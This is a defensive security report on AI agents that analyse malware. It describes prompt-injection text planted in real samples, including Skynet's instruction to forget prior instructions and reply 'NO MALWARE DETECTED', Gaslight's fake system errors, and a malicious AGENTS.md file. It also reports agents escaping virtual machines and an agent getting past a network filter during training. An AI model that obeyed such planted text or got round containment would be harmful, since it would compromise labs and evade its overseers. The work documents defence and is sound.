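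Lack of feedback protects a lab less if the malware author can practise beforehand. All the agents in these two experiments are open source, and anyone can buy access to most commercial models, so an author who guesses which agent a lab uses can test text on a copy of it. Changing the agent's prompts and tools makes this harder, but only while the changes stay secret.

Mantis failed mainly when the agent never reached the planted text. A malware author has an advantage here, because an agent examining a sample will usually read its text without being lured to it.

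Some work from 2026 is closer to malware analysis, but each experiment covers only part of the problem. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) placed injections inside executable files and influenced the report that a model wrote using Ghidra. This attack spoils a static-analysis verdict but involves no command. The AI Now attack did lead to a harmful command, but the agent was reviewing an open-source library, not compiled malware. Neither experiment tested the scenario that Radey and colleagues conjecture, in which an agent runs a hostile program and then obeys it. Defences have had even less attention. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* found no earlier academic work on protecting reverse-engineering agents from instructions inside executable files.

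CAI's filters would also be harder to use in a malware lab. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report a false alarm rate below 0.1%, but they don't describe the harmless material they tested, and that rate would be unlikely to hold for malware. Malware analysts routinely examine concealed commands and the scripts that unpack them. A filter that returned an error for each one would hide evidence from the model, and a ban on writing such scripts would stop the agent from unpacking a sample in the usual way. The lab could save the blocked text for a person to read, but that person would then have to do that part of the analysis. The container interferes much less with the analysis, because it lets the agent read everything and restricts only what its commands can reach.

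## Malware that writes to the AI reading it, 2025 to 2026

In the Mantis and CAI experiments, researchers wrote the planted text and chose the agents that would read it. Malware authors have been putting text for AI models into real samples since at least January 2025. Security companies have published several of these texts, which show what the authors wanted the model to do, but there is much less evidence about whether any model did it.

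### FRUITSHELL

FRUITSHELL is a short script for PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. It opens a reverse shell, a connection from the infected computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The connection code is scattered across variables named after fruit. The author left a two-line comment for "LLM and AI" at the top of the script. It begins "There is no need to analyze this file" and describes the script as a harmless prime number generator. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study from Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) found no code for generating primes in the script.

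PowerShell ignores comments, so this one can affect only a reader of the script. Running the script would show that the comment is false, because a prime number generator has no reason to contact another computer. But an agent that believed the first line might never run the script.

Google's threat intelligence group has reported attackers using FRUITSHELL, but this doesn't show that its comment helped them. Other malware authors have copied the comment anyway. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None is a version of FRUITSHELL, and they range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

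Copying was easy because FRUITSHELL is publicly available, according to Assured (2025). Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind, probably the same comment, to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The copying shows that several attackers expect an AI model to read their scripts. It is weak evidence about whether the comment works, because adding two lines takes almost no effort.

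### Skynet

A compiler discards comments, so malware authors have to store messages to the model as data in compiled programs. Skynet contains such a message, a request that the model forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded the program to VirusTotal in early June 2025, and Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described it later that month.

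Check Point Research tested the text on OpenAI's o3, which was connected through MCP to the decompiler IDA Pro. The model ignored the planted instruction and continued its analysis. GPT-4.1 did much the same in an identical test. The researchers describe only one test per model and report no success rate, so the instruction could still work occasionally.

Skynet is also a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do. Check Point Research thought the text was badly written and the program was half finished, because it sets up resources it never uses and prints the data it collects to the console. One of the company's researchers told The Stack that it was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

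Skynet has other defences against analysis besides the text. It quits if started outside the expected temporary folder, and it looks for signs of a virtual machine in the computer's firmware details, network card address and list of running processes. A run in an ordinary analysis sandbox would therefore probably record very little, which would leave an agent more dependent on reading the code that contains the text.

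### macOS.Gaslight

A year later, a more capable malware author tried a different kind of text. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a Mac program that someone uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. The program steals browser data and the file where macOS stores passwords, and gives its operator an interactive shell. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea.

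The program contains 38 fabricated system messages, totaling 3.5 KB of text. They report an expired access token, a lack of memory, a full disk and a series of failed operations, and some warn of security flaws. The author formatted them the way an analysis harness might format its own prompt, so the model may fail to distinguish the sample's data from the harness's messages. SentinelLABS believes the aim is to make an agent stop, shorten its analysis or refuse to continue.

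Skynet's text tells the model to ignore its instructions, a familiar sign of prompt injection. Gaslight's text instead gives the model plausible reasons to stop, such as failed tools or a full disk. Agents encounter these problems in their ordinary work, so messages about them may not seem suspicious. CAI was fooled in a similar way when it mistook a planted command for the kind of finding it was looking for.

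A harness can defend fairly simply against false reports about its own condition by checking whether the disk is full or the token has expired. If ordinary software decides when a session has failed, it matters less what the model believes. If an agent stopped early and the harness had recorded no fault, the analyst would also have a reason to look at the sample again.

It is unknown whether Gaslight's messages have ever worked. SentinelLABS didn't report showing them to a model. It studied the program without running it, because the sample lacked the settings that the operator supplies at startup, including the encryption key and the details of the Telegram account used to control the program. An analysis agent with the same file could start the program but would see little of what it does under its operator's control, so the agent too would have to rely heavily on the file that contains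 the messages.

Some malicious software packages have used cruder methods. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, a Japanese account of research by the security company ESET, mentions a Python package containing an instruction to overlook the malicious code and report the package as clean. A JavaScript package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context window. Attackers have also added text meant to trigger a refusal, a technique ESET calls GuardBreaker.

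### What the 35% figure measures

Of these reports, only the Talos study gives a success rate. It covers 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026, from four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The techniques range from simple comments to what Talos calls template spraying, which is designed to trick particular models. Some of the malware developers are clearly capable. According to *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter (Cadieux, 2026), MANTLEMAZE also switches off security software by exploiting flawed drivers, which run with deep access to Windows.

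Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, which implies a lower average across all the techniques. Cadieux omits "best" and gives 35% as the rate for the techniques in general. Fetterman's version is preferable because it comes from the study itself.

Neither the newsletter nor the study's opening summary identifies the models, the prompts or the number of runs behind the figure. The choice of models matters most, because a rate of 35% could mean that the attack worked on every model about a third of the time, or that it always worked on about a third of the models and never on the rest. In the first case, a lab could protect itself by repeating the analysis, since three independent runs would all go wrong only about 4% of the time. In the second, a lab using a vulnerable model would get the same wrong answer however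 often it repeated the analysis.

The figure's precision depends on the number of runs. Seven successes in 20 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%, while 350 in 1,000 would give one of about 32% to 38%. If Talos tried many techniques and reported the best, chance would also have inflated the figure somewhat, especially with few runs.

The prompts may have had an easier target in these tests than a full agent would be. Fetterman describes the target as a pipeline that extracts text from a sample and submits it to a model. That model has only the text to judge by. An agent that also runs the sample can compare the malware author's text with what the program did, and for FRUITSHELL that comparison would be enough to show that the sample is malicious.

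It would also help to know how often the same models reached the wrong verdict without the planted text. Models misjudge some malware anyway, so the effect of the text is the difference between the two error rates.

The 35% rate is far below the success rates of over 90% in the Mantis and CAI experiments, but the comparison is loose because those researchers attacked agents that had shell access, counted different outcomes and could practise on the agents they meant to hijack. A malware author may have no idea which model will read the sample. Even so, 35% is high for text that takes so little effort to add. A lab that let files through on the model's verdict alone could miss about one in three of the samples that used the best of these techniques.

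### Whether the text is always detectable

Fetterman also argues that the planted text is always detectable because it must always be plaintext, meaning readable without decryption. The text does have to be readable by the time the model acts on it, but it doesn't have to be readable in the file.

Malware authors routinely hide other text. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that encrypted content, like the code of a packed program, may be revealed only when the program runs. Skynet's author encrypted most of the program's strings, and Gaslight's author encoded the script that steals data. Both left their messages to the model readable, though they could presumably have hidden those too.

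They had good reason to do so if they expected a model to read only the file, since encryption would hide the message from the model as well as from a scanner. Fetterman's argument is therefore mostly right for static analysis, but it fails for dynamic analysis, because a running sample decrypts its own text and the recording tools may then pass it to the model. The text could also come from a server the attacker controls and never be in the file. A scan of the file before the run would miss the text in either case.

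The lab can instead check text as it enters the prompt, as some filters do. The text is usually readable by then, but the check still has to recognise it as an attack. Cadieux recommends flagging commands addressed to analysis systems. Skynet's message and the FRUITSHELL comment would be easy to catch this way. Gaslight's error messages might not be, because an error message needn't contain a command.

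Some malware also contains prompts that are not aimed at the analyst. CLOSEDQUORUM, another program that Talos found, asks four commercial models to vote on whether it should steal data, inject code or make itself permanent on the computer. Help Net Security reports that the copy Talos examined had only placeholder access keys, so the researchers never saw it complete an attack. The prompts are therefore the best evidence of the program's purpose, and a filter that deleted them, as CAI's filters could, would hide that evidence.

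The 84 samples can't show how often malware authors hide their messages, because of the way Talos looked for them. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit Talos used, which searches existing records about files without downloading or running the files. The records include extracted strings, antivirus labels and behaviour logged by sandboxes. One search filter looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. It could find a message that a sample put into a file name or a command during a sandbox run, but it would probably miss one that the sample decrypted only in memory. A collection made this way would consist mainly of readable messages even if hidden ones were common, though there is no evidence that they are.

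### What the authors wanted

Nearly all the known texts are meant to cause a wrong verdict or an aborted analysis. The FRUITSHELL comment could cause either, because it describes the script as trustworthy and discourages the model from examining it.

| Case | What the author wanted from the model | Harm | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL, January 2025 | To believe that the script generates prime numbers and skip it | Wrong verdict or aborted analysis | Others copied the comment; its effect is unclear |
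| Skynet, June 2025 | To reply that it found no malware | Wrong verdict | Failed against o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| Python package | To report the package as clean | Wrong verdict | Unknown |
| JavaScript package | To run out of room before reaching the malicious code | Aborted analysis | Unknown |
| macOS.Gaslight, May 2026 | To believe that its own session was failing | Aborted analysis | Unknown |

No publicly known sample appears to have tried to make an analysis agent run a command or leak data. The idea dates back to at least June 2025, when Check Point Research pointed out that some analysis setups let the model run shell commands. It made sure that its own model could do no damage before showing it Skynet. In September 2026, ESET warned that attackers might hijack the calls an agent makes to outside tools such as unpackers, according to ITmedia.

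One likely reason is that a wrong verdict already helps a malware author a great deal, and the author can try for one without knowing anything about the lab. A harmful command is less likely to work, because it has to suit the agent's tools and machine, and many models that read malware may have no shell. This could change as more labs adopt agents that have one.

Researchers are searching for text addressed to AI, so the absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that malware authors don't often put readable commands for analysis agents in their files. It is weaker evidence about text that appears only when the malware runs. A lab whose agent obeyed such a command might also fail to notice, or might prefer not to publish it.

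### The AGENTS.md file

Attackers have already aimed commands at coding agents. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions about a project, so the agents look for them. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes the contents as instructions, disguised as engineering notes, to install a malicious JavaScript package and send out session tokens, which let whoever has them use an account without logging in.

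The researchers couldn't establish how the file got there, but they assume a compromised website made the browser download it, which can happen without a click. They reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and say they stopped the original attack before it did meaningful damage. TechRadar gives no success rate for either agent. It also leaves unclear whether an agent on the customer's own machine had followed the file's instructions before the researchers found it.

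Of the four harms, this is an attempt at a harmful command and a data leak, and therefore at hijacking. It is the closest real case to the attack that Radey and colleagues conjecture, but it differs in how the text reached the model. A malware writer has to get the model to mistake evidence for an instruction, whereas an AGENTS.md file is supposed to contain instructions, so an agent that follows one is doing what its developers intended. The researchers therefore don't consider the weakness a bug, and they expect it to remain open.

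Malicious add-ons for agents exploit the same trust. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports on packages of instructions and code, called skills, that attackers disguised as useful tools for the agent OpenClaw. A skill's code can use any permissions the user has already given the agent. A user has to choose to install a skill, whereas the AGENTS.md file apparently arrived without the customer's knowledge. In both cases, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

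A malware lab could run into the AGENTS.md problem if it built its analysis agent on a coding agent. Samples often arrive as archives of many files, and one of those files could have a name that the agent treats as a source of instructions. The researchers advise users not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, because outsiders can put files there. The folder where a lab unpacks its samples deserves at least as much suspicion, since an attacker wrote nearly everything in it. The lab can start the agent in a different folder and turn off the automatic loading of instruction files. The agent could still open the file as evidence, but the file would have no more authority than any other text in the sample.

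## The REMnux lab: free commands inside an isolated machine

HackSynth and EnIGMA+ gave agents an open shell when nobody was attacking them. Agents have almost the same freedom on REMnux, a free Linux toolkit for malware analysis, even though the attacker wrote most of what they read there. REMnux's creator, Lenny Zeltser, built an MCP server that connects agents to the toolkit. The agent may run nearly any command, so the lab has to limit the damage from a bad one. In *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, Zeltser calls the isolation of the container or virtual machine "the primary security boundary".

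### What the server offers and what it blocks

The server gives an agent more than 200 tools. The analyze_file call identifies a file's type and runs a preset group of tools on it, about 16 for a Windows program at the standard setting. *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer* describes a session in which one such call took 51 seconds and found two layers of packaging around the malicious code. The suggest_tools call names suitable tools without running them, so the analyst or the agent can review the plan first. The run_tool call runs whatever command the agent gives it.

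As with debug_exec in EnIGMA+, one call that accepts any command removes any limit that the narrower calls might have set. In REMnux, the designer intended this. According to the server's documentation, the goal "isn't restricting shell access" but giving the agent a practitioner's knowledge. For example, many analysis tools return an error code when they find something suspicious. An ordinary shell would report a failure, but the server interprets each tool's codes.

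REMnux's source code rejects only commands that contain a null byte (a character that can cut a file path short), delete everything from the root of the file system, or format a disk. The last two rules keep the agent from wrecking its own session by accident, as HackSynth sometimes did. The server still lets the agent delete individual folders, take administrator rights, install packages, and download a script and run it immediately.

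In February 2026 the developers removed a filter that stopped the agent from feeding text straight into an interpreter such as Python, and another that stopped it from inserting one command's output into a second command. They explain in the source code that such techniques all allow arbitrary code to run, so blocking some while allowing others is inconsistent. The filters had also interfered with ordinary work, such as decoding files in batches. The decision is reasonable, because a hijacker needs only one open route to running code and analysts use many of these routes every day.

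The server also instructs the agent's software to treat all tool output as untrusted, but the documentation doesn't assume that the model will comply. The attacks on CAI support this caution, since they succeeded even though CAI was already labelling outside content as data. The server doesn't filter the output for planted text, because the analyst needs to see exactly what the attacker put in the sample. This preserves evidence that would be lost with CAI's filters in a malware lab, but it also lets planted instructions reach the model intact.

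Most of the preset tools examine files without running them. For dynamic analysis, REMnux's *Use Artificial Intelligence* lists an add-on, off by default, that lets the agent control the debugger x64dbg on a separate Windows virtual machine. Another add-on lets the agent search recordings the analyst has exported from Procmon. In this arrangement, REMnux is the agent machine and the Windows machine is the detonation machine. The agent could also use run_tool to start a Linux sample on REMnux itself, which would put the sample on the same machine as the agent's commands.

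### The case for leaving the shell open

A takeover does harm only if the attacker's commands reach something of value. Isolation keeps valuable things out of reach without relying on the model to recognise a trick or a filter to anticipate a command. If an attacker gains full control of a virtual machine that holds only one sample and two hours of tool output, the analyst deletes the machine, restores a clean copy and loses two hours of work. A filter that stopped nine in ten harmful commands would still leave a serious risk on a machine full of access keys, because the attacker can try again with the next sample.

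In return, the analyst can use the agent fully. Zeltser explains that when the standard tools fail, the agent can write a script to reassemble a Windows program from fragments or decode a disguised file. As a smaller benefit, REMnux's developers say they don't have to update a list of approved commands whenever the toolkit changes.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* supports part of this argument. A harness can check a command before it starts, but if that command starts another program, the harness can't see or control that program. Attackers exploit this by reaching a forbidden tool through an approved one. Operating system restrictions cover every process, however it was started. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, bases this advice on its experience with coding agents and gives no success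 rates.

REMnux's documentation doesn't report any test in which a hijacked agent attacked the lab. The case for the design therefore rests on an argument about what a hijacker could reach, which holds only if the machine is disposable, isolated and free of valuable data. REMnux leaves users to ensure this. If an analyst runs the server in local mode on an everyday laptop, outside any container or virtual machine, the agent gets an unrestricted shell without the isolation that is supposed to make it safe.

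### Where the agent runs

According to a summary in Zeltser's *Articles on Malware Analysis*, the two most important decisions in this kind of lab are where the agent runs and what it is allowed to reach. If the agent runs inside the lab, the lab's isolation also covers the agent's shell, notes and settings. But the lab then needs a connection to the model's provider, unless the model runs locally.

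The analyst can instead run the agent on a workstation and have it send commands to REMnux. The REMnux machine then needs no internet access, according to REMnux's guide to using AI. But the planted text now reaches an agent outside the boundary. A coding agent on a workstation usually has a shell there too, so a hijacker can have the agent run commands on the workstation instead of on REMnux.

The first arrangement, running everything on REMnux, protects better against hijacking, because a lab can restrict one outgoing connection fairly tightly, whereas a workstation holds everything the analyst can open. It is also the simplest to set up, because the toolkit comes with an agent and the server already configured. Even so, Portland State University's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* recommends a version of the workstation arrangement for local labs. The university's *Malware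 Analysis Lab Setup* warns students never to analyse malware on their own machines. Students who run the agent on their workstations still keep the sample off them, but the model that reads the sample's text may be able to act on those machines.

For dynamic analysis, the agent should also run on a different machine from the sample. Otherwise the sample can read the agent's notes or change its tools without any prompt injection. Zeltser's design puts two virtual machines on a host-only network, which has no route to the internet, and adds a single permitted path out. A host-only network usually still connects the virtual machines to the physical computer, so a careful analyst disables that link too.

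### Snapshots, credentials and time limits

Reverting to a snapshot removes any program a hijacker has installed and any instruction the agent has saved for later, but it can't retrieve data that has already left the lab. The lab has to revert the agent machine as well as the detonation machine, or text from one client's sample could influence the next analysis. NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding agent sandboxes regularly, for example weekly, because they accumulate keys, code and confidential files. Weekly is too infrequent for a malware lab, which should start each case from a clean copy.

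The agent machine should therefore hold few credentials worth stealing. NVIDIA advises starting with none and adding only those the task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens. A hijacker could still use such a token before it expires, but only for the job it covers. Limiting credentials this way would have helped in the CAI demonstration, where the agent gave away an access key.

The key for the model's provider is harder to remove, since the agent uses it on every turn. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes one solution, a product called OpenShell. The agent sends its request to a router outside the sandbox. The router removes any key the agent supplied, adds the real one and forwards the request, so the agent can use the model without holding the real key. This is the vendor's own description, but the principle is simple enough that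 a lab could build a similar router itself.

Time limits mainly protect against tools that hang. REMnux's server stops a command after five minutes by default, and in a preset analysis it passes on at most 40 KB of output from each tool and 120 KB in total. These limits wouldn't stop a tarpit like the one in Mantis, where each command finishes quickly and the agent keeps issuing more. A lab also needs a limit on the time or cost of the whole session.

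A time limit can also hide evidence, because a command that stops after five minutes misses anything the sample does later. The agent must also be able to tell whether a tool found nothing or didn't finish. The server's summaries now record timeouts separately. They also use the label "not assessed" for output that the server couldn't interpret. The server used to report such output as "clean", which could have misled an agent even without an attacker.

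### Egress control

NVIDIA lists egress control among its three mandatory measures, because without it a hijacker can send out data or take remote control of the machine. A strict rule blocks every outgoing connection except the one to the model's provider. The rule must also cover DNS lookups, since an agent can send data out inside them. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated servers.

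The rule should sit outside the agent's container, unlike HackSynth's firewall, so that the agent can't change it. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Prevent an AI Assistant From Making Unauthorized Outbound Connections?* (2026) describes such a setup for a product called NemoClaw. The agent's container can reach the network only through a gateway that checks each connection. Administrator rights inside the container don't give the agent control of the gateway. Again, the description is the vendor's own and includes no test results.

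Egress control restricts the analyst more than the other measures do. The agent can't install a missing program, look up an address in an online database or download the next part of the malware. REMnux includes so many tools that there is less need to install more, and a lab can add others to the snapshot before the session. A person can look up addresses from a separate machine and give the agent the results. The sample's own network traffic is harder to replace, because some malware does nothing until its operators send it an order.

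### A simulated network and a stand-in server

The toolkit includes INetSim for ordinary network replies, according to REMnux's tool tips. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* goes further by using a model to build a command-and-control server for one kind of malware, Mirai, which infects internet-connected devices and makes them flood other computers with traffic.

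In their system, a model first reads Mirai's code through the decompiler Ghidra and writes a specification of how it communicates: the server's address, the opening exchange, the layout of each order and the number that stands for each type of attack. The model then uses the specification to write a server in Python. The analyst can type the name of an attack, and the server converts it into the bytes that Mirai uses for that attack.

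The researchers tested this on a closed network of three virtual machines. One ran Mirai, another ran the stand-in server, and a third recorded the attack traffic. Before it continues, Mirai checks whether one of Google's public name servers answers. It then contacts a fixed address. Network rules on the infected machine redirected both kinds of traffic to the stand-in server, so the researchers didn't have to alter the sample.

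The model got all 20 items of the specification right, and the server fully reproduced 7 of Mirai's 10 attacks. An eighth attack started but didn't finish. The other two never appeared, because they need a working name server or web server and the closed network had neither. Mirai received the orders for them, but an analyst who saw only the traffic might have concluded that it lacked those attacks. The researchers expect adding the missing servers would fix this.

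Mirai's source code has been public since 2016, so the model might have remembered the answers. To check this, the researchers changed the server's address, the encryption key and the numbers for all 10 attacks. The model found the new values and the server again reproduced 7 attacks, but only after the researchers had corrected a mistake in their altered version and given the model a tool for reading raw bytes. The second experiment makes simple recall an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a first attempt.

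Both tests used versions of Mirai built from public source code and observed each attack for 10 seconds. Malware with stronger encryption or an unfamiliar design could be much harder to analyze. Broader evidence for stand-in servers comes from RIoTMAN, an older system that adapts its replies as the malware runs but doesn't use a language model. The Mirai paper cites a result in which RIoTMAN got about 79% of 3,024 samples to attack or spread. The two results measure different things, but together they suggest that an isolated lab can still observe a good deal of malware that waits for orders.

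If a downloader fetches harmful code that only the real operators have, a stand-in server can't supply it, so the lab must obtain the code some other way or let the sample connect to the live server. Because the operators could then watch and respond, the lab should connect only the detonation machine, briefly, and keep the agent machine behind its own egress rule. The operators' replies would still reach the model through the network log.

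The Mirai researchers also tried to avoid sending data to a provider. They first tested models they could run locally, including Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but these often invented parts of the specification. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.5 and later 4.7. Staying offline would have made their results much less accurate on this task. Both named local models date from 2024, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones.

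### One harmful command in three setups

REMnux's documentation includes an example of planted text that tells the agent to ignore its instructions, download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The REMnux server's short list of blocked commands would not block these commands. If the agent obeyed, the script could collect documents and access keys, send them to the attacker and open a connection for remote control.

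If the agent runs on an analyst's laptop and uses its own shell there, the script has the analyst's permissions. It can read personal files, saved keys and notes on other cases, and may be able to reach other computers in the office. Reverting the malware's virtual machine doesn't remove the script, because the script ran on the laptop.

In a lab with open internet access, the script runs inside the agent's virtual machine. It can't reach the analyst's own files as long as the machine shares no folders with the host. But the attacker still gets the case notes and any keys on the machine, and can use the machine to attack strangers until the analyst reverts it. The attacker also learns that someone is studying the sample. An analyst could easily mistake this lab for an isolated one, because the malware can't reach the physical computer.

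With egress control, the download fails, so the script never runs. The gateway logs the attempt, so the analyst can see that the agent may have obeyed planted text and which address the attacker uses.

| | Analyst's laptop | Lab with open internet | Lab with egress control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the script arrive? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Files within its reach | Everything the analyst can open | The current case and anything else on the agent machine | None, since it never runs |
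| Other computers within its reach | The internet and perhaps the office network | The internet and the lab's other machines | None |
| Recovery | Replace keys and clean the laptop | Revert the machines and replace any stolen keys | Revert the machines and check the analysis |

An attacker who expects egress control would choose a command that needs no download, such as one that deletes the logs, alters the agent's notes or corrupts the sample's output. The effects would stay on the agent machine and any machine the agent controls, but they could still spoil the analysis.

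### The provider and the agent's own records

Egress control leaves the connection to the model's provider open. The sample stays on REMnux, but Zeltser notes that extracted strings, network indicators and summaries go to the provider. A sample from a real attack may contain a victim's passwords or the targeted company's name. The REMnux project advises against using default or free models for real cases, because their providers might train on the data.

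A hijacker might also try to use this connection. A provider's customers usually share the same addresses, so a rule that checks only the address can't distinguish the lab's account from an attacker's. A router like the one in OpenShell prevents this by replacing whatever key the agent supplies. Some providers also offer web search or page fetching that runs on their own servers, where the lab's egress rules don't apply, so a lab that wants a single path out has to switch those features off too.

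Isolation does nothing for the accuracy of the agent's report. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly leaves out manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility.

REMnux's server has a few features that make an honest mistake less likely. It separates findings based on a program's code from those based only on strings or other data in the file. The agent can also call the server to check whether any code refers to a given string, which could expose a sentence that the malware's author planted for an AI to read. The server also instructs the agent to treat a malware family's name in a filename as an unverified lead. Zeltser has not published figures on how much these features improve the agent's verdicts. The features help only if the agent uses them and reports the results faithfully, which a hijacked agent may not do.

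If the analyst copies out the agent's notes before reverting the machine and gives them to the next session, any text planted in them survives the revert. Saving the raw tool output separately helps, because a new agent or a person can start again from it without reading the first agent's conclusions.

### Shared folders

Analysts have to move samples into the lab and results out. When REMnux's server runs on the workstation, one of its tools can send the lab any file the analyst can read, and another can save a file from the lab to any folder the analyst can write to. A hijacked agent could use the first to copy private keys into the lab and the second to plant a file that the workstation will later open or run. An optional setting, off by default, confines both tools to one folder. File transfer is one of the few areas where the server's own restrictions matter more than the virtual machine.

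The transfer software needs the same scrutiny as the virtual machine. Version 0.1.73 of the server fixed a flaw in its file-transfer code that could let material from inside the lab run commands on a Windows workstation.

Analysts sometimes share a folder between the host and the lab, usually to handle files above the server's 200 MB transfer limit. REMnux warns that this weakens isolation and shows how to make an evidence folder read-only from inside the lab. A hijacked agent can still read everything in that folder, so it should contain only the current case. The lab also needs a folder it can write results to, and the analyst should treat anything in it as potentially hostile.

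### Flaws in the boundary, and agents that got out

REMnux's documentation allows either a container or a virtual machine as the boundary, but a virtual machine offers better protection. A container shares its kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host, so a kernel flaw can give code in the container control of the whole computer. NVIDIA recommends a full virtual machine or something similar, which has its own kernel, and adds that the extra delay is often small compared with the time the model takes to answer. The separate kernel is a strong reason to choose a virtual machine for a lab that runs hostile programs.

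Virtual machines have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent using GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine through flaws in the software that ran it. The company then repeated the challenge with updated software and fewer features, both sensible precautions for a malware lab. The test used a capable model that was trying to escape. A malware author would have the harder task of using planted text to get the lab's agent to try, without the agent's provider or the lab stopping it. Still, the test weakens the assumption that a hijacked agent can do only what the sample could already do, because the agent may be better than the malware's author at finding a way out.

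Two AI companies also disclosed containment failures in 2026. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. In September, Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. These incidents didn't happen in malware labs and don't provide a failure rate. But both companies have far more staff and money for containment than most labs that would install REMnux, and their agents still reached systems they were supposed to be cut off from.

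These cases weaken the argument for relying on one boundary, especially one that each user has to configure, but they don't make the open shell a bad choice in every lab. If the agent machine holds no valuable keys or unrelated case files, an escape onto a dedicated computer will expose much less than an escape onto an analyst's laptop. A lab can also check for configuration mistakes before a sample arrives by trying, from inside the agent machine, to contact an outside address and open a file on the host. Both attempts should fail, and the analyst should repeat them whenever the network or virtual machine settings change.

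## Approval of commands: evidence from coding agents

A lab that doesn't want to depend on isolation alone can require a person or an automated check to approve each command before it runs. PentestGPT let a person do this, but nobody measured how often that person would catch a bad command. Researchers have measured this for coding agents, the most widely used agents with a shell.

Coding agents combine three ways of approving commands: a person approves each one, fixed rules approve those that match them, or a second model judges the rest. Anthropic has published figures on all three for its own agent, Claude Code. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code, the independent studies deserve extra weight.

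### A person approves each command

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that, by default at the time, Claude Code could read files but asked the user before changing a file or running most commands. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They may disagree with plans more often than with commands, or read them more closely.

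Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so developers on their own computers may do better. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, since they stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

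Independent surveys also find that people approve commands without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning people about the danger may not be enough. These figures are self-reported.

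Even an attentive person may not understand a command they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and listed the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains. A malware analyst has the same difficulty when an agent asks to run a decoder it has just written.

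People caught more in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven that overreached. The clear descriptions may have helped, but the participants also had nothing to do except supervise, whereas a developer is usually trying to finish something else.

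### Fixed rules approve some commands

Anthropic's first answer to approval fatigue was an agent sandbox. The user chooses which folders and network addresses the agent may use, and shell commands within those limits run without asking for approval. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the host, according to Anthropic's documentation. An analyst who connects Claude Code to REMnux through MCP would therefore need to run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

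Users' own rules are often much looser. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which has almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Some sensible rules also can't be written as command patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code, gives the example "never commit secrets", which depends on a file's content. A lab's rule against sending a client's data to an outside service has the same problem.

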